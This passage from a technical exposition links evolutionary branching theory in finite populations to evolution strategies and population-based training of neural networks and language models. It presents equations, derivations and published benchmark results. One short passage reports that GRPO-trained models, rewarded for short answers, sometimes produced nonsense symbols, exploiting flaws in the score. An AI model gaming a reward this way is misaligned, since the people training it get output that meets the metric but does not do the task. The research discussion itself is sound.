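In each generation of the simulations, every individual played all the others and then died. The program drew N offspring at random, giving each parent a chance proportional to its total payoff. One offspring in a hundred mutated, by a step with a standard deviation of 0.02. With N = 8,000, the population split as soon as it reached 0.6. With N = 1,000, it stayed there for a while before splitting, and the delay varied widely between runs with identical settings. With N = 200, it stayed near 0.6 and did not split.

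### Selection, drift and mutation in one equation

To explain these results, Wakano and Iwasa followed the trait's standing variance V. Once the mean has reached the branching point, the expected change in V over a generation is

ΔV = (1 − 1/N) · w₂ · V² − V/N + (1 − 1/N) · μσ²

Here N is the population size and, as in the canonical equation, μ is the mutation probability and σ² the step variance.

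The first term represents disruptive selection, which favours individuals far from the mean. An individual at distance d from the mean has a fitness advantage of w₂d²/2. By the Price equation, selection changes the average of d² by the covariance of d² with fitness. If the traits follow a bell curve, the variance of d² is 2V², so the covariance is w₂V².

Drift reduces the variance V by V/N each generation. Some parents leave several offspring and others leave none, and siblings resemble each other, so a random sample of N offspring has on average slightly less variance than the pool it came from. Drift removes 1/200 of the variance per generation when N is 200, and 1/8,000 when N is 8,000.

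Mutation adds μσ² regardless of the current spread. The factor 1 − 1/N, which is close to 1, appears because random sampling also removes a little of what selection and mutation have just added.

When the variance V is tiny, mutation has a stronger effect than drift or selection, and V grows. The loss to drift grows in proportion to V and may stop this growth. The effect of selection grows with the square of V, so if V becomes large enough, selection outweighs drift and V grows faster and faster. With N = 200, mutation and drift balance at a variance of about 0.0008, but selection takes over only above about 0.049, so the variance would have to rise about sixtyfold by chance.

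In a larger population, drift may be too weak to stop the growth at any value of V. Setting ΔV to zero gives a quadratic equation in V, which has no solution if

4μσ² · (N − 1)² · w₂ > 1

Wakano and Iwasa call a split under this condition deterministic branching, because it does not depend on chance. Below the threshold, they call it stochastic branching, in which the population stays in a single cluster until a chance fluctuation pushes its variance over the barrier. For large N, the condition is (1/N)² < 4w₂μσ², where 1/N is the strength of drift.

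### Why a population of 1,000 can still be slow

With μ = 0.01, σ = 0.02 and w₂ = 0.1, the threshold is near N = 790. A population of 1,000 is above it and should not depend on chance to split, yet the simulated populations of that size were slow to split.

The threshold comes from an equation for the expected change per generation, but the actual change can be far from it. Wakano and Iwasa add a random term with a standard deviation of V · √(2/N). At N = 1,000, expected growth is slowest, at 0.0000015 per generation, when V is about 0.005. The random change there is typically about 0.00022, some 150 times as large.

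The expected variance is also a poor guide to a typical run, because the few runs in which the variance shoots up raise the average. Random changes in proportion to V have a downward pull of their own: a rise of 10% followed by a fall of 10% leaves V 1% lower. For a typical run, this doubles the effective loss to drift and moves the threshold to about N = 1,580. At N = 1,000, the variance then tends to hover near 0.002 until chance carries it beyond about 0.018. (These figures follow from the equation with its random term, but Wakano and Iwasa did not publish them.)

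For this game, their formula gives an average wait of about 11,000 generations at N = 1,000 and roughly half a million at N = 200. Without drift, selection and mutation would take about 1,500 generations to produce a split at N = 1,000. The small population that never split could therefore probably have done so eventually, but the expected wait is too long for a practical experiment.

The predicted average waits agreed well with the simulations, although the distribution of waits over 1,000 runs at N = 1,000 fitted less closely. The equation assumes a single bell-shaped cluster, so it can describe the cluster broadening but, unlike the simulations, cannot describe what happens to the two branches after the split.

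### Branches that form and disappear

In *Delayed evolutionary branching in small populations* (2007), Claessen, Andersson and colleagues simulated the later stages in a model loosely based on lake fish. The trait is the share of its life a fish spends feeding in one of two habitats. The more time fish spend in a habitat, the better they forage there, so specialists do better than generalists at the branching point. A larger lake holds more fish, but their average density and the way they compete stay the same.

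A population of about 18,700 fish in a lake took 8,600 generations to divide into complete specialists, while a population of about 750 took 69,000. The delay before the split rose steeply for populations smaller than about 1,900, and those with fewer than about 370 fish did not split within ten million generations.

Two processes caused the delay. First, the mean trait wandered away from the branching point and for long periods moved against the selection gradient. While it was away, selection mostly pushed the whole population back instead of favouring both extremes. Second, populations that did split often lost one of the new branches soon afterwards. Two young branches are so alike that selection hardly corrects their relative numbers, which drift until one branch disappears. Claessen and colleagues recorded 90 such extinctions in 33 simulations. In 79% of them, the branch that died was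 closer to the edge of the region where both types could coexist, so drift in the traits had probably weakened it first.

Unpublished notes by Boettiger divide branching into four phases and also identify the fragile coexistence of young branches as the step that most often determines how long branching takes. In Wakano and Iwasa's analysis, by contrast, the delay occurs before any branches form. The two accounts are compatible, since a population may have to broaden by chance several times before a pair of branches survives.

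A split is not always permanent. Débarre and Otto (2016), in *Evolutionary dynamics of a quantitative trait in a finite asexual population*, distinguish three kinds of stochastic branching by population size. Very small populations are almost never seen to branch. In intermediate ones, branches appear and disappear repeatedly, and in larger ones they appear and last for substantial periods. Someone who examined an intermediate population only once might find one cluster or two, and neither result would show which kind of population it was.

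A delayed split may also never happen. In the model in *Two-dimensional adaptive dynamics of evolutionary public goods games* (Johnson, Altrock and Kimmel, 2021), individuals evolve both their contribution to a public good and the size of the group they share it with. The population can split anywhere along a curve of singular points, but until it does, it drifts along the curve towards full contribution and the smallest groups, where it can no longer split. Simulations of 200 individuals with identical settings had three outcomes: some populations split permanently, some split and then lost their free-riders, and some reached the end of the curve without splitting. Once the free-riders had died out, the remaining population could not split again. In the standard theory, which assumes an infinite population, every population would have split.

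Chance may even move the point at which a population comes to rest. Bhat (2025), in *A stochastic field theory for the evolution of quantitative traits*, derives an equation for populations whose size fluctuates. If b and d are an individual's birth and death rates and n is the population size, the mean trait follows the slope of

(b − d) − (b + d)/n

The second part favours variants with fewer births and deaths, and it vanishes as n grows. If the trait affects this turnover, the mean trait value may not stay at the singular point. Bhat suggests that this could hinder branching in finite populations in general.

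### More mutation makes a split easier

Mutation affects the threshold only through the product μσ², so a breeder can compensate for a small population with more frequent or larger mutations. The threshold depends on N², so halving the population requires four times as much μσ². Wakano and Iwasa tested whether only the product matters by reducing it to a quarter, once by lowering μ and once by lowering σ. Both changes lengthened the waiting times, and the two sets of times were indistinguishable, even though at N = 1,800 one setting maintained about 150 distinct variants and the other about 50.

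Claessen and colleagues also found that raising either the mutation rate or the step size shortened the delay and allowed smaller populations to split. But they reject the idea that a suitable mutation rate can cancel the effect of population size, because every combination of rate and step size they tried had a critical population size below which a split was not expected in any realistic time.

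The canonical equation requires mutations to be rare, but frequent mutations help a small population to split. At N = 1,000, the simulated game produced about ten mutants per generation, thousands of times more than the conditions of Baar and colleagues allow. The mean trait still reached 0.6, but its speed was not proportional to N, as the equation implies. A population of 1,800 should get there nine times as fast as one of 200, but it took about 2,000 generations compared with about 5,000, only two and a half times as fast.

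The variance equation explains part of the difference. The mean moves at a speed equal to the variance V times the selection gradient. Without selection, V would settle at about N · μσ², which gives exactly the canonical equation's speed for this way of reproducing. But the simulations started from uniform populations, and V takes on the order of N generations to build up, so the larger population covered most of the distance before it had the variation that the canonical equation assumes.

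In a breeding experiment with 100 models, the two requirements are hard to meet together. If w₂ is 0.1 and steps have a standard deviation of 0.3, deterministic branching requires at least one copy in 350 to be a mutant, while the canonical equation requires far fewer than one in 1,500. This comparison is rough because the variance equation assumes that many variants are present at once. If the breeder alters every copy, as many do, a standard deviation of 0.016 is enough to pass the branching threshold. Such a population could split readily, and the canonical equation would predict its path poorly.

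Drift also depends on how the breeder allocates copies. The loss of variance is proportional to the variance in the number of copies that equally good models receive. Allocating copies evenly therefore weakens drift, as a larger population would, and random errors in the scores strengthen it. On a fixed test, where no lasting split is possible, more mutation only widens the single cluster around a peak.

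## Evolution strategies and small random changes to a model's weights

Evolution strategies fix the width of that cluster in advance. In every generation the breeder scatters copies around a single parent, scores them, moves the parent and discards the copies. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied the method to all the weights of large language models:

1. For each of N copies, draw a list ε of random numbers, one per weight, from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1.
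2. Add σ · ε to the parent's weights and score the resulting copy.
3. Turn each score into a z-score Z, by subtracting the average of the N scores and dividing by their standard deviation.
4. Add up Z · ε over all the copies, multiply the sum by α/N, where α is the learning rate, and add the result to the parent's weights.

Evolution strategies shift the parent's weights in the direction of a copy's random changes if the copy scores above average, and in the opposite direction if it scores below average.

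The original evolution strategy was closer to adaptive dynamics. In 1965 Ingo Rechenberg compared one parent with one offspring and kept the better of the two. Later versions instead took a weighted average over all the copies, and Salimans and colleagues used such an average in 2017 to train networks that play Atari games.

### The slope that the parent follows

Let F be the score as a function of the weights. The noise-averaged fitness J is the average score of the copies around a parent θ, or J(θ) = E[F(θ + σε)]. With a single weight, the copies form a bell curve centred on θ. If the centre moves up a little, copies become more common above it and rarer below it, and the relative change at a point x is (x − θ)/σ² per unit of movement. The slope of J is therefore the average of F(x) · (x − θ)/σ². Since x − θ is σε, this is

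slope of J = E[F(θ + σε) · ε] / σ

So the average of score times noise, which the breeder can compute from the copies alone, points up the slope of J. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) gives the general derivation. F itself doesn't have to have a slope, which helps when a model's answers are simply right or wrong. Subtracting the average score doesn't change the expected direction, because the noise averages to zero, and dividing by the standard deviation changes only the length of the move.

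To compare this with the canonical equation, suppose that the breeder weights each copy by its score divided by the average score, and moves the parent to the weighted average of the copies. The expected move is then σ² times the slope of J, divided by J. (This comparison follows from the two formulas and is not a published result.)

| | Canonical equation | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Share of copies that mutate | μ, close to 0 | 1 |
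| Variance of steps | σ², or a matrix C | σ² for every weight, no covariances |
| Population size | multiplies the speed | leaves the expected speed unchanged |
| Slope | of fitness at the resident | of fitness averaged over the noise |
| Constant | ½ | 1 |

Population size drops out because all the copies contribute to one move, so more copies only make the direction more accurate.

The canonical equation's factor of one half disappears here because the update uses the scores of poor copies as much as those of good ones, whereas mutants that step in the wrong direction die out. In an invented example, a parent scores 0.50 and its two copies, with noise of +1 and −1, score 0.40 and 0.30. Neither copy could replace the parent, so by the invasion test the population stays where it is. But the average of score times noise is (0.40 − 0.30)/2 = 0.05, so the update moves the parent in the positive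 direction. If the scores lie on a parabola, a move of +0.1 raises the parent's score to 0.5035.

The expected move is also the selection term of the Price equation. When the noise follows a bell curve, the regression slope in Frank's version of that term equals the slope of fitness averaged over the noise, however large the noise is.

In the canonical equation, the advance is proportional to the steepness of the slope, but using z-scores can remove this dependence. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) shows that on an even slope with exact scores, the parent's expected advance is α however steep the slope is. The advance becomes proportional to steepness only when random errors dominate the differences between scores.

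### Thirty copies of a language model

Before 2025, researchers doubted that the method could work on networks with billions of weights. Qiu and colleagues say earlier work used 10,000 or more copies on networks with at most a few million weights, although Sarkar and colleagues report that the largest population Salimans's team used was 1,440. Qiu and colleagues used 30 copies, noise of 0.001 and 500 updates on open models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. The task was Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Accuracy rose from 10.0% to 60.5% for a Qwen model with 3 billion weights and from 31.2% to 66.8% for one with 7 billion. The best reinforcement-learning runs reached 32.5% and 55.1%, even though the researchers tuned those runs separately for each model and used the same evolution-strategy settings for every model.

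Later comparisons found smaller differences. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) used evolution strategies to train a newer Qwen model with 4 billion weights on four tasks, with 30 copies and noise of 0.0015. After 300 updates, the model reached 78.6% on Countdown, compared with 74.5% for GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method that scores several answers to the same question against each other. On the other three tasks, evolution strategies led by 1.5 to 5.2 percentage points.

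Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, compared GRPO with evolution strategies using equal amounts of computation. They trained a Llama model with 3 billion weights on school mathematics and tested it on six benchmarks. GRPO raised its average accuracy on a single attempt from 44.1% to 47.1%, and evolution strategies raised it to 45.9%. But the chance that at least one of 32 attempts was correct fell from 78.6% to 77.0% under GRPO and rose to 80.4% under evolution strategies. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) reports a similar advantage for evolution strategies on repeated attempts.

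Sarkar and colleagues used much larger populations with a method called EGGROLL. It builds the noise for each matrix of weights from two thin matrices, so one processor can run many copies of the model at once. They trained a small language model from scratch with up to 1,048,576 copies per update. The model predicted text better than a network of the same depth and width trained by ordinary gradient descent, but the largest run took about 180 times as many processor hours. They also fine-tuned a model with 14 billion weights, which raised its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, from 13% to 30%.

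Thin-matrix noise tests the claim that only the covariance of mutations matters. Its entries have the same variances as ordinary noise and no covariances, but each copy can move only in a very restricted set of directions. Kaya and Hashemi (2026) prove in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* that the average update still equals the exact gradient on any landscape with constant curvature, for noise of any size. On other landscapes, the restriction changes the average update when the noise is not small. This agrees with the canonical equation, in which the matrix C is enough to describe mutation only when steps are small.

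### Progress when every copy is worse

Copies that improve on the original model are common at the start of training, even though thirty random directions cover almost nothing of a space with billions of dimensions. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added random noise of 0.005 to models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights and found that the share of improved copies rose steadily with model size.

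Dailey and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on Sudoku and Countdown, using 30 copies, noise of 0.001 and a fixed set of 800 problems. Partway through training, the share of copies that beat the parent fell to zero, but the parent's score kept rising. They took saved versions of the parent, drew 300 random directions for each and scored every direction at several distances. Directions that scored relatively well at long distances mostly did so at short ones too, even where every copy was worse than the parent.

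This works because random noise in so many dimensions has almost the same length in every copy. If the landscape curves down about equally in all directions, every copy loses about the same amount, and the remaining differences show which directions point uphill. The team also tried moving the parent towards only the best of the 30 copies, scaling the move down to the usual length. This improved the parent, but less than the weighted average did.

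In their model of a single update, the expected improvement is approximately

α · G² / √(G² + σ² · tr(Q²)/2 + τ²/σ²) − α² · tr(Q)/(2N)

where G is the steepness of the slope, Q is the matrix of downward curvatures, tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and τ is the size of random errors in the scores. If σ is too small, the errors hide the differences between copies. If it is too large, curvature hides them. The best value is the fourth root of 2τ²/tr(Q²). Smaller noise, at which some copies beat the parent, produced much slower progress in the experiments. The theorem of Baar and colleagues sets a similar lower limit on the size of steps.

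The number of copies, N, affects only the last term, a penalty for moving sideways on a curved landscape. Once N is large enough to make this penalty negligible, more copies do not help. On Sudoku, the improvement levelled off at about 30 copies. Ba and colleagues found that larger models need fewer copies. After 300 updates on school mathematics, the reward was higher with 64 copies than with 8 for a model with 0.5 billion weights (0.53 against 0.44), but almost the same for a model with 3 billion (0.90 against 0.89). Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, got improvements with only two copies once they stopped normalising the scores. With two copies, the z-scores are always +1 and −1 unless the scores are equal, so normalising makes a trivial difference move the parent as far as a large one.

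Most of the parent's movement is in directions that hardly affect the score. For a model with 7 billion weights and 30 copies, Dailey and colleagues estimate that the parent moves about 15,000 units in irrelevant directions for each unit it moves up the slope. Hoy and colleagues treat this movement as a random walk in which the squared distance from the starting point grows to α² · d · T/N after T updates, where d is the number of weights. With their settings and 4 billion weights, the formula gives distances of 87 after 100 updates and 173 after 400, and the measured distances were 87.28 and 173.00. This is the simplest form of genetic drift, acting on weights that hardly affect the score, and the squared distance is proportional to 1/N, as in models of finite populations.

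### Tall narrow peaks and low broad ones

When the noise is very small, J and F have nearly the same slope, and the parent goes where the canonical equation predicts. Larger noise can reverse the direction. In an invented example with one weight, fitness is the sum of two bell-shaped peaks. One has height 1 and width 0.1 and stands at 0. The other has height 0.6 and width 1 and stands at 2. Averaging over noise multiplies the height of a peak of width s by s/√(s² + σ²):

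| Noise σ | Tall narrow peak | Low broad peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.54 |

Suppose the parent starts at 0.2, on the side of the tall peak. With noise of 0.02, the slope of J is about −2.5, almost the same as the slope of F, and the parent climbs the tall peak. With noise of 0.5, the slope is about +0.07 and the parent moves towards the broad peak, as it would even if it started at the top of the tall one. The averaged heights of the two peaks are equal when the noise is about 0.135.

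With more weights, less noise is needed to favour the low peak. If each peak has the same width in every direction, the reduction in height applies once per weight, and with 27 weights even noise of 0.02 favours the low peak. Sarkar and colleagues prove more generally that, as networks grow, the averaged slope approaches the plain slope if σ shrinks faster than 1/√d. If σ shrinks more slowly, the gap between the two slopes keeps growing on some smooth landscapes. The difference comes from changes in curvature, since constant curvature lowers J by the same amount everywhere and so leaves its slope unchanged.

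For 7 billion weights, 1/√d is about 0.000012, far below the 0.001 that Qiu and colleagues used. But the theorem sets no threshold for a particular network, so the canonical equation could still have predicted the right direction. The correlations between short and long distances in the Sudoku runs suggest that its prediction would have been roughly right.

Biologists know the preference for broad peaks as survival of the flattest. Under heavy mutation, a population on a low, broad peak can outgrow one on a tall, narrow peak because fewer of its offspring land where fitness is low. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, gives the long-run growth of a population on a bell-shaped peak of height h and width s as

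h · (2 / (2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν)))^(d/2), with ν = σ²/s²

and cites experiments with viruses that confirmed the prediction. For the two peaks above, the formula puts the change of preference at a mutation size of about 0.12, slightly below the 0.135 for evolution strategies. Offspring in a biological population keep their parents' mutations and add their own, so the population spreads more widely than a single mutation would take it. Evolution strategies start again from one parent each time. Harris considers symmetric mutation a poor assumption for AI systems that design their successors, but it describes evolution strategies exactly.

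### Do evolution strategies find robust models?

The most direct evidence comes from a small network of about 167,000 weights, which Lehman and colleagues trained in 2018, once with evolution strategies and once with a method that estimates the slope of the parent's own score. According to Qiu and colleagues, the models trained with evolution strategies withstood random changes to their weights better.

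The evidence is weaker for language models. Qiu and colleagues suggest that noise smooths a jagged reward landscape, which makes flaws in the score harder to exploit because the weights near an isolated high-scoring solution rarely score well. When they rewarded short answers, models trained using GRPO with little or no penalty for departing from the original model sometimes produced nonsense symbols, while models trained using evolution strategies did not. But they trained on only two prompts, and they say there is still no direct evidence for the smoothing hypothesis.

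Hoy and colleagues mixed the weights of a model trained by evolution strategies with those of one trained by GRPO, in several proportions, and found no substantial drop in accuracy in any mixture. The two methods had apparently reached different parts of one broad region. Survival of the flattest requires a choice between separate peaks, and this experiment found no sign of separate peaks.

In the Sudoku runs, the models even became more sensitive to noise as training went on. Noise of 0.001 left the original model's average score almost unchanged but substantially lowered the trained models' scores. This is consistent with the theory because J depends on a peak's height as well as its breadth. A parent may therefore climb from a low plateau onto a more sharply curved peak if the copies still do better there on average.

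A model that tolerates random noise may still lose other abilities during training. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) found more forgetting than under GRPO and attributed it to the large changes in the weights. In experiments by Hoy and colleagues, training on four tasks in turn with evolution strategies reduced accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 77.5% to 73.8%, while GRPO ended at 78.3%. On a test of following instructions, however, evolution strategies gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3. Ba and colleagues found no broad forgetting, although their models' weights had moved 41 to 44 times as far as under GRPO, and they attribute the earlier result to overfitting on a small training set. The score does not select for these other abilities, so they change only through drift and through weights they share with the trained task. Predicting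 how they change would require measuring how the same weight changes affect both them and the trained task. The matrix C contains this information for behavioural traits.

### Why the population cannot split

Every copy takes the same test, so the fitness landscape is fixed and cannot maintain two types. A copy's z-score depends on the other copies, but computing z-scores only shifts and rescales the original scores, so it never changes which of two copies scores higher.

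This population could not split in two even if each copy's score truly depended on the other copies. In the public-goods game of Wakano and Iwasa, two branches form only after variance builds up over generations. Here the breeder merges all the copies into one parent each generation, which resets the variance to σ². If the parent is at a fitness minimum, with better copies on both sides, their pulls cancel on average. Once chance moves the parent to one side, it continues in that direction toward higher fitness.

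Merging can also leave the parent at a point where no competing population would stay. Suppose fitness has two peaks of height 1 and width 0.5, at −1 and 1, and the noise is 1. The averaged fitness then has a single maximum at 0, in the valley between the peaks. The parent settles there and scores 0.27, although its copies score 0.60 on average and a model at either peak would score 1.

Random changes to a real language model's weights do produce varied copies that a breeder could keep apart. Gan and Isola tested 500 randomly changed copies on seven tasks and found mostly specialists, because the changes that helped most with one task tended to hurt on others. They also drew 5,000 copies, kept the 50 that did best on the training problems and had them vote on each answer. This method mostly matched or beat reinforcement learning and evolution strategies with equal training computation, though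 each answer required running 50 models. The 50 copies remain distinct only because the breeder stores them separately and never breeds from them.

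## Population-based training and selection among hyperparameters

Population-based training breeds from many networks at once without merging them, so variation can build up over several rounds of selection. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, introduced the method as a way to tune hyperparameters during training. In its standard form, each network in the population repeats this cycle:

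1. It trains for a set number of steps with its own hyperparameters.
2. If it then scores in the bottom 20%, it discards its weights and hyperparameters and copies both from a random network in the top 20%.
3. After copying, it multiplies each hyperparameter by 0.8 or 1.2 and goes back to training.

In one variant, a network copied a random rival only if a statistical test on their last ten episodes of play favoured the rival. For networks that generate images, hyperparameters were multiplied by 0.5 or 2. Populations of game-playing networks had 10 to 80 members, with 1 to 10 million steps of play between rounds of selection. With 40 networks on 15 tasks in a simulated 3D world, the best network's average score was 106% of human performance, compared with 93% under random search. Random search trains the same number of networks with random hyperparameters and no copying. Populations of ten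 or fewer gave more variable and sometimes worse results.

The mutation rate is far too high for the canonical equation, because every copy is a mutant and a round can replace a fifth of the population. The size of the mutations is more promising, because a change of 20% is small compared with the range of starting values in the 3D tasks, where the highest learning rate was 500 times the lowest.

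In *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) applied the method to eight copies of a Qwen model with 4 billion weights, which they trained on logic puzzles using reinforcement learning. Validation scores were noisy, so the team replaced a copy only if it was in the bottom quarter and trailed the best copy by more than both 5% of the best score and one standard deviation of the scores. If a copy had a smaller deficit, they kept its weights and changed only its hyperparameters. There were about 55 hyperparameters, 35 of which set how often each kind of puzzle appeared. Each mutation changed about a fifth of the 55, or about eleven traits at once, mostly by multiplying or dividing them by 1.1 to 1.5.

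### A preference for quick gains

A high learning rate helps a network explore, and a low one helps it settle near a good solution. Lowering the rate usually raises the score at once, even when lowering it later would lead to a better final score. Suppose a network with a high learning rate scores 60 after one round and 80 after ten, while the same network with a low rate scores 65 and 70. Selection after every round would remove the high rate before its advantage appeared.

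*Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (Dalibard and Jaderberg, 2021) reports this on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Population-based training cut the learning rate from the start, and its schedule gave 71.7% accuracy, compared with 76.6% for a hand-tuned schedule. The paper's remedy is to divide the population into groups. One group competes on current scores, and the others compete on how fast their networks improve when trained with the next group's hyperparameters. This raised accuracy to 76.5%.

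The damage can take a long time to show. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues, 2025) trained 32 networks to control simulated robots, with selection every million steps. On a two-legged walker, population-based training scored 3,822 after 50 million steps and random search scored 3,309. After a billion steps, random search scored 7,005 and population-based training only 3,870. Population-based training also fell behind random search on three of the other four robots.

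Doulazmi and colleagues describe two kinds of collapse. In one, selection drives the learning rate so low that the networks can no longer leave a mediocre solution. In the other, repeated copying fills the population with near-identical networks. The second kind occurred even when all the networks kept the same hyperparameters throughout.

Biased mutation might explain some of the fall in learning rates, but selection is the more likely cause. Although the factors 0.8 and 1.2 average 1, a rise and a fall together multiply a learning rate by 0.96, so even without selection, a lineage with 50 of each would end with 13% of its original rate. However, Doulazmi and colleagues used 0.8 and 1.25, which cancel exactly, and the learning rate still collapsed.

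Their remedy uses four groups of eight networks, with selection every 1, 10, 25 and 50 million steps respectively. Good networks can migrate between groups, but a group with less frequent selection copies only the weights, not the hyperparameters, from a group with more frequent selection. This version scored 9,545 on the walker.

The best interval depends on the task. *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts* (Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman, 2025) reports that earlier versions with eight networks did best on a simulated humanoid with an interval of 10% or 33% of the training budget, but on a one-legged hopper with 1% or 3.3%. The paper's own version starts at 1% and, whenever progress stalls, partly randomises the weights and doubles the interval. On average across eight tasks, it clearly beat five earlier versions with untuned intervals. When their intervals were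 tuned, using four times as much computation, one of the five scored slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Some versions use Bayesian optimisation to predict good hyperparameters from earlier results instead of choosing new ones at random, but they still favour quick gains. Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman (2025) point out in *To be greedy, or not to be* that the theory behind these versions guarantees only that their results approach those of the greedy schedule, which always takes the largest immediate gain. They conclude that no existing version was best both when quick gains improve later results and when they make later results worse.

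Invasion fitness therefore depends on the interval between selection rounds as well as on the learning rate. Selection may favour a rate when rounds come every 50 million steps and oppose it when they come every one million. Forecasting would require measuring the selection gradient over the interval the breeder uses, and repeating the measurement as training proceeds. In one of Xu and colleagues' puzzle runs, the learning rate first rose and later fell, while the number of answers sampled per puzzle tended to increase.

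### Weights are inherited too

A copy also gets its donor's weights, and part of the benefit comes from them. On one maze task, Jaderberg and colleagues got a score of 96.1 when networks copied both weights and hyperparameters. Copying only weights scored 74.2 and copying only hyperparameters scored 81.5, both below the 82.2 from random search.

The language-model experiments separate selection from mutation. Xu and colleagues trained eight learners on the puzzles from a carefully tuned starting point and from a poor one, and measured average accuracy late in training:

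| | Tuned start | Poor start |
|---|---|---|
| Independent learners | 75.4% | 40.9% |
| Selection without mutation | 77.7% | 70.1% |
| Selection with mutation | 77.6% | 76.4% |

Without mutation, all the learners had the same hyperparameters, so selection could act only on differences in weights. Selection on weights alone prevented most of the decline from the poor start. Adding mutation brought a further gain from the poor start but none from the tuned start, as expected if the selection gradient was already close to zero there.

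On another benchmark, Xu and colleagues combined the population's final hyperparameters into one fixed setting and trained new learners with it. These learners did better than those with the original setting but worse than the evolving population, so the final hyperparameters alone could not account for the evolving population's success.

### A theory for many networks and fast training

Borghi, Im and Pareschi (2026), in *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics*, derive an equation for how hyperparameters evolve under population-based training. In their model, a network has weights θ and hyperparameters h. Training moves θ down the slope of a loss function, with random noise. About once per unit of time, each network copies another, chosen with probability proportional to e^F, where F is the other network's fitness. It then adds noise with standard deviation σ to the copied hyperparameters.

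They simplify this model in two steps. First, they let the number of networks grow without limit, so that random effects average out and a deterministic equation describes the joint distribution of weights and hyperparameters. They prove this when the training noise has a simple form and fitness is bounded and does not change too abruptly.

Next, they let training become infinitely fast compared with selection. All networks with hyperparameters h then settle into a fixed distribution of weights before the next copying event, and only the distribution of h evolves. Selection acts on what they call the effective fitness:

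Φ(h) = log(average of e^F over trained networks with hyperparameters h)

Effective fitness differs from average fitness. Suppose one setting always produces networks with fitness 1, while another produces networks with fitness 0 or 2 with equal probability. Both average 1, but the second has an effective fitness of about 1.43 because its networks with fitness 2 are copied disproportionately often.

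If ρ(h) is the share of the population with hyperparameters h, then

dρ/dt = (ρ reweighted by e^Φ and spread out by mutation) − ρ

The first part describes the new copies, and the second describes the networks they replace. When selection and mutation are weak, this becomes a standard equation in mathematical biology, in which types with above-average Φ become more common, types with below-average Φ become rarer, and mutation spreads the population out like diffusion.

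Assuming that training is infinitely fast leaves out two effects that matter in practice. Copied weights have no influence, because training erases every trace of them before the next selection. There is also no difference between short-term and lasting gains, because every network finishes training before it competes. The reduced equation therefore cannot reproduce the premature fall in learning rates. It describes hyperparameters evolving on a fixed landscape, which is the simplest case for the canonical equation.

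Borghi and colleagues simulated 100,000 networks on a simple problem, with 20, 50 or 100 training steps between rounds. With more steps, the hyperparameters came closer to the distribution that the reduced equation predicts. The differences were smaller after four rounds.

### Standing variance times gradient

Mutation in this model is unbiased, so only selection moves the average hyperparameter m. Borghi and colleagues show that

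dm/dt = (average of h, weighted by e^(kΦ(h))) − m

The selection strength k multiplies fitness. The larger it is, the more the copying favours the best networks.

The canonical form follows if the population is narrow. (The steps below are a calculation from their equation, not a published result.) Close to m, effective fitness is roughly a straight line, Φ(m) + g · (h − m), where g is its slope. If fitness differs little across the population, the weights e^(kΦ) are then proportional to about 1 + k · g · (h − m). The average of h − m is zero and the average of its square is the standing variance V, so the weighted average of h is m + k · g · V. Therefore

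dm/dt = V · k · g

Here k · g is the selection gradient, because a rare type y among residents x grows at the rate e^(k(Φ(y) − Φ(x))) − 1, and the slope of this rate in y at y = x is k times the slope of Φ. The mean therefore moves at a speed equal to the standing variance times the selection gradient, as in Wakano and Iwasa's game. The equation has the canonical form and does not require rare mutations but, like the Price equation, it requires a forecast of V.

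Under the original rule, the top 20% replace the bottom 20%. If hyperparameters and scores follow bell curves, a similar calculation shows that the mean hyperparameter moves by 0.56 · V · g/s per round, where g is now the slope of the score and s is the standard deviation of all the scores. If only the hyperparameter affected the score, s would equal the steepness of the slope times √V, so the mean would move by 0.56 · √V however steep the slope was. If most of the spread in scores comes from differences in weights or from luck, s hardly depends on the slope, and the speed is again proportional to V · g. Normalising scores has the same effect in evolution strategies.

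### The convergence theorem

Borghi and colleagues also prove that the mean can approach the best setting. They assume that effective fitness has a single highest point h*, that it falls off clearly on all sides and that no distant setting comes close to matching it. The starting distribution must also extend to h*. Then for any tolerance and any finite period, there is a selection strength at which the squared distance between m and h* is, at time t, at most

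e^(−t) · (initial squared distance) + (1 − e^(−t)) · tolerance/2

The required strength of selection depends on the landscape, the starting population and the length of the period. The proof relies on selection so strong that nearly all copies come from networks already close to h*. The canonical equation describes the opposite situation, where a population has no variants near the optimum and gets there by small steps. The eight learners that Xu and colleagues gave a poor start were closer to the canonical case, since they all started from one bad setting or slight mutations of it.

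The theorem is about the mean and does not imply that the population becomes narrow. It also does not cover landscapes with several equally good settings, where Borghi and colleagues expect there may be more than one stable distribution.

### When the linear formula overshoots

Borghi and colleagues tested the theory on a problem with two weights and a fitness of 1.2 − θ₀² − θ₁². Fitness is highest when both weights are zero, but training pulls both towards a hyperparameter h. A second hyperparameter sets the training noise. If we ignore this noise, effective fitness is 1.2 − 2h², with slope −4h. They used a selection strength of 100, replaced every network in each round and mutated every copy with a standard deviation of 0.1. Mutation therefore adds a variance of 0.01 per round, and selection leaves little variation from earlier rounds.

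If the mean is m and the standing variance is 0.01, the linear formula predicts that one round changes the mean by 100 × 0.01 × (−4m) = −4m. The new mean would be −3m, on the other side of the optimum and three times as far from it.

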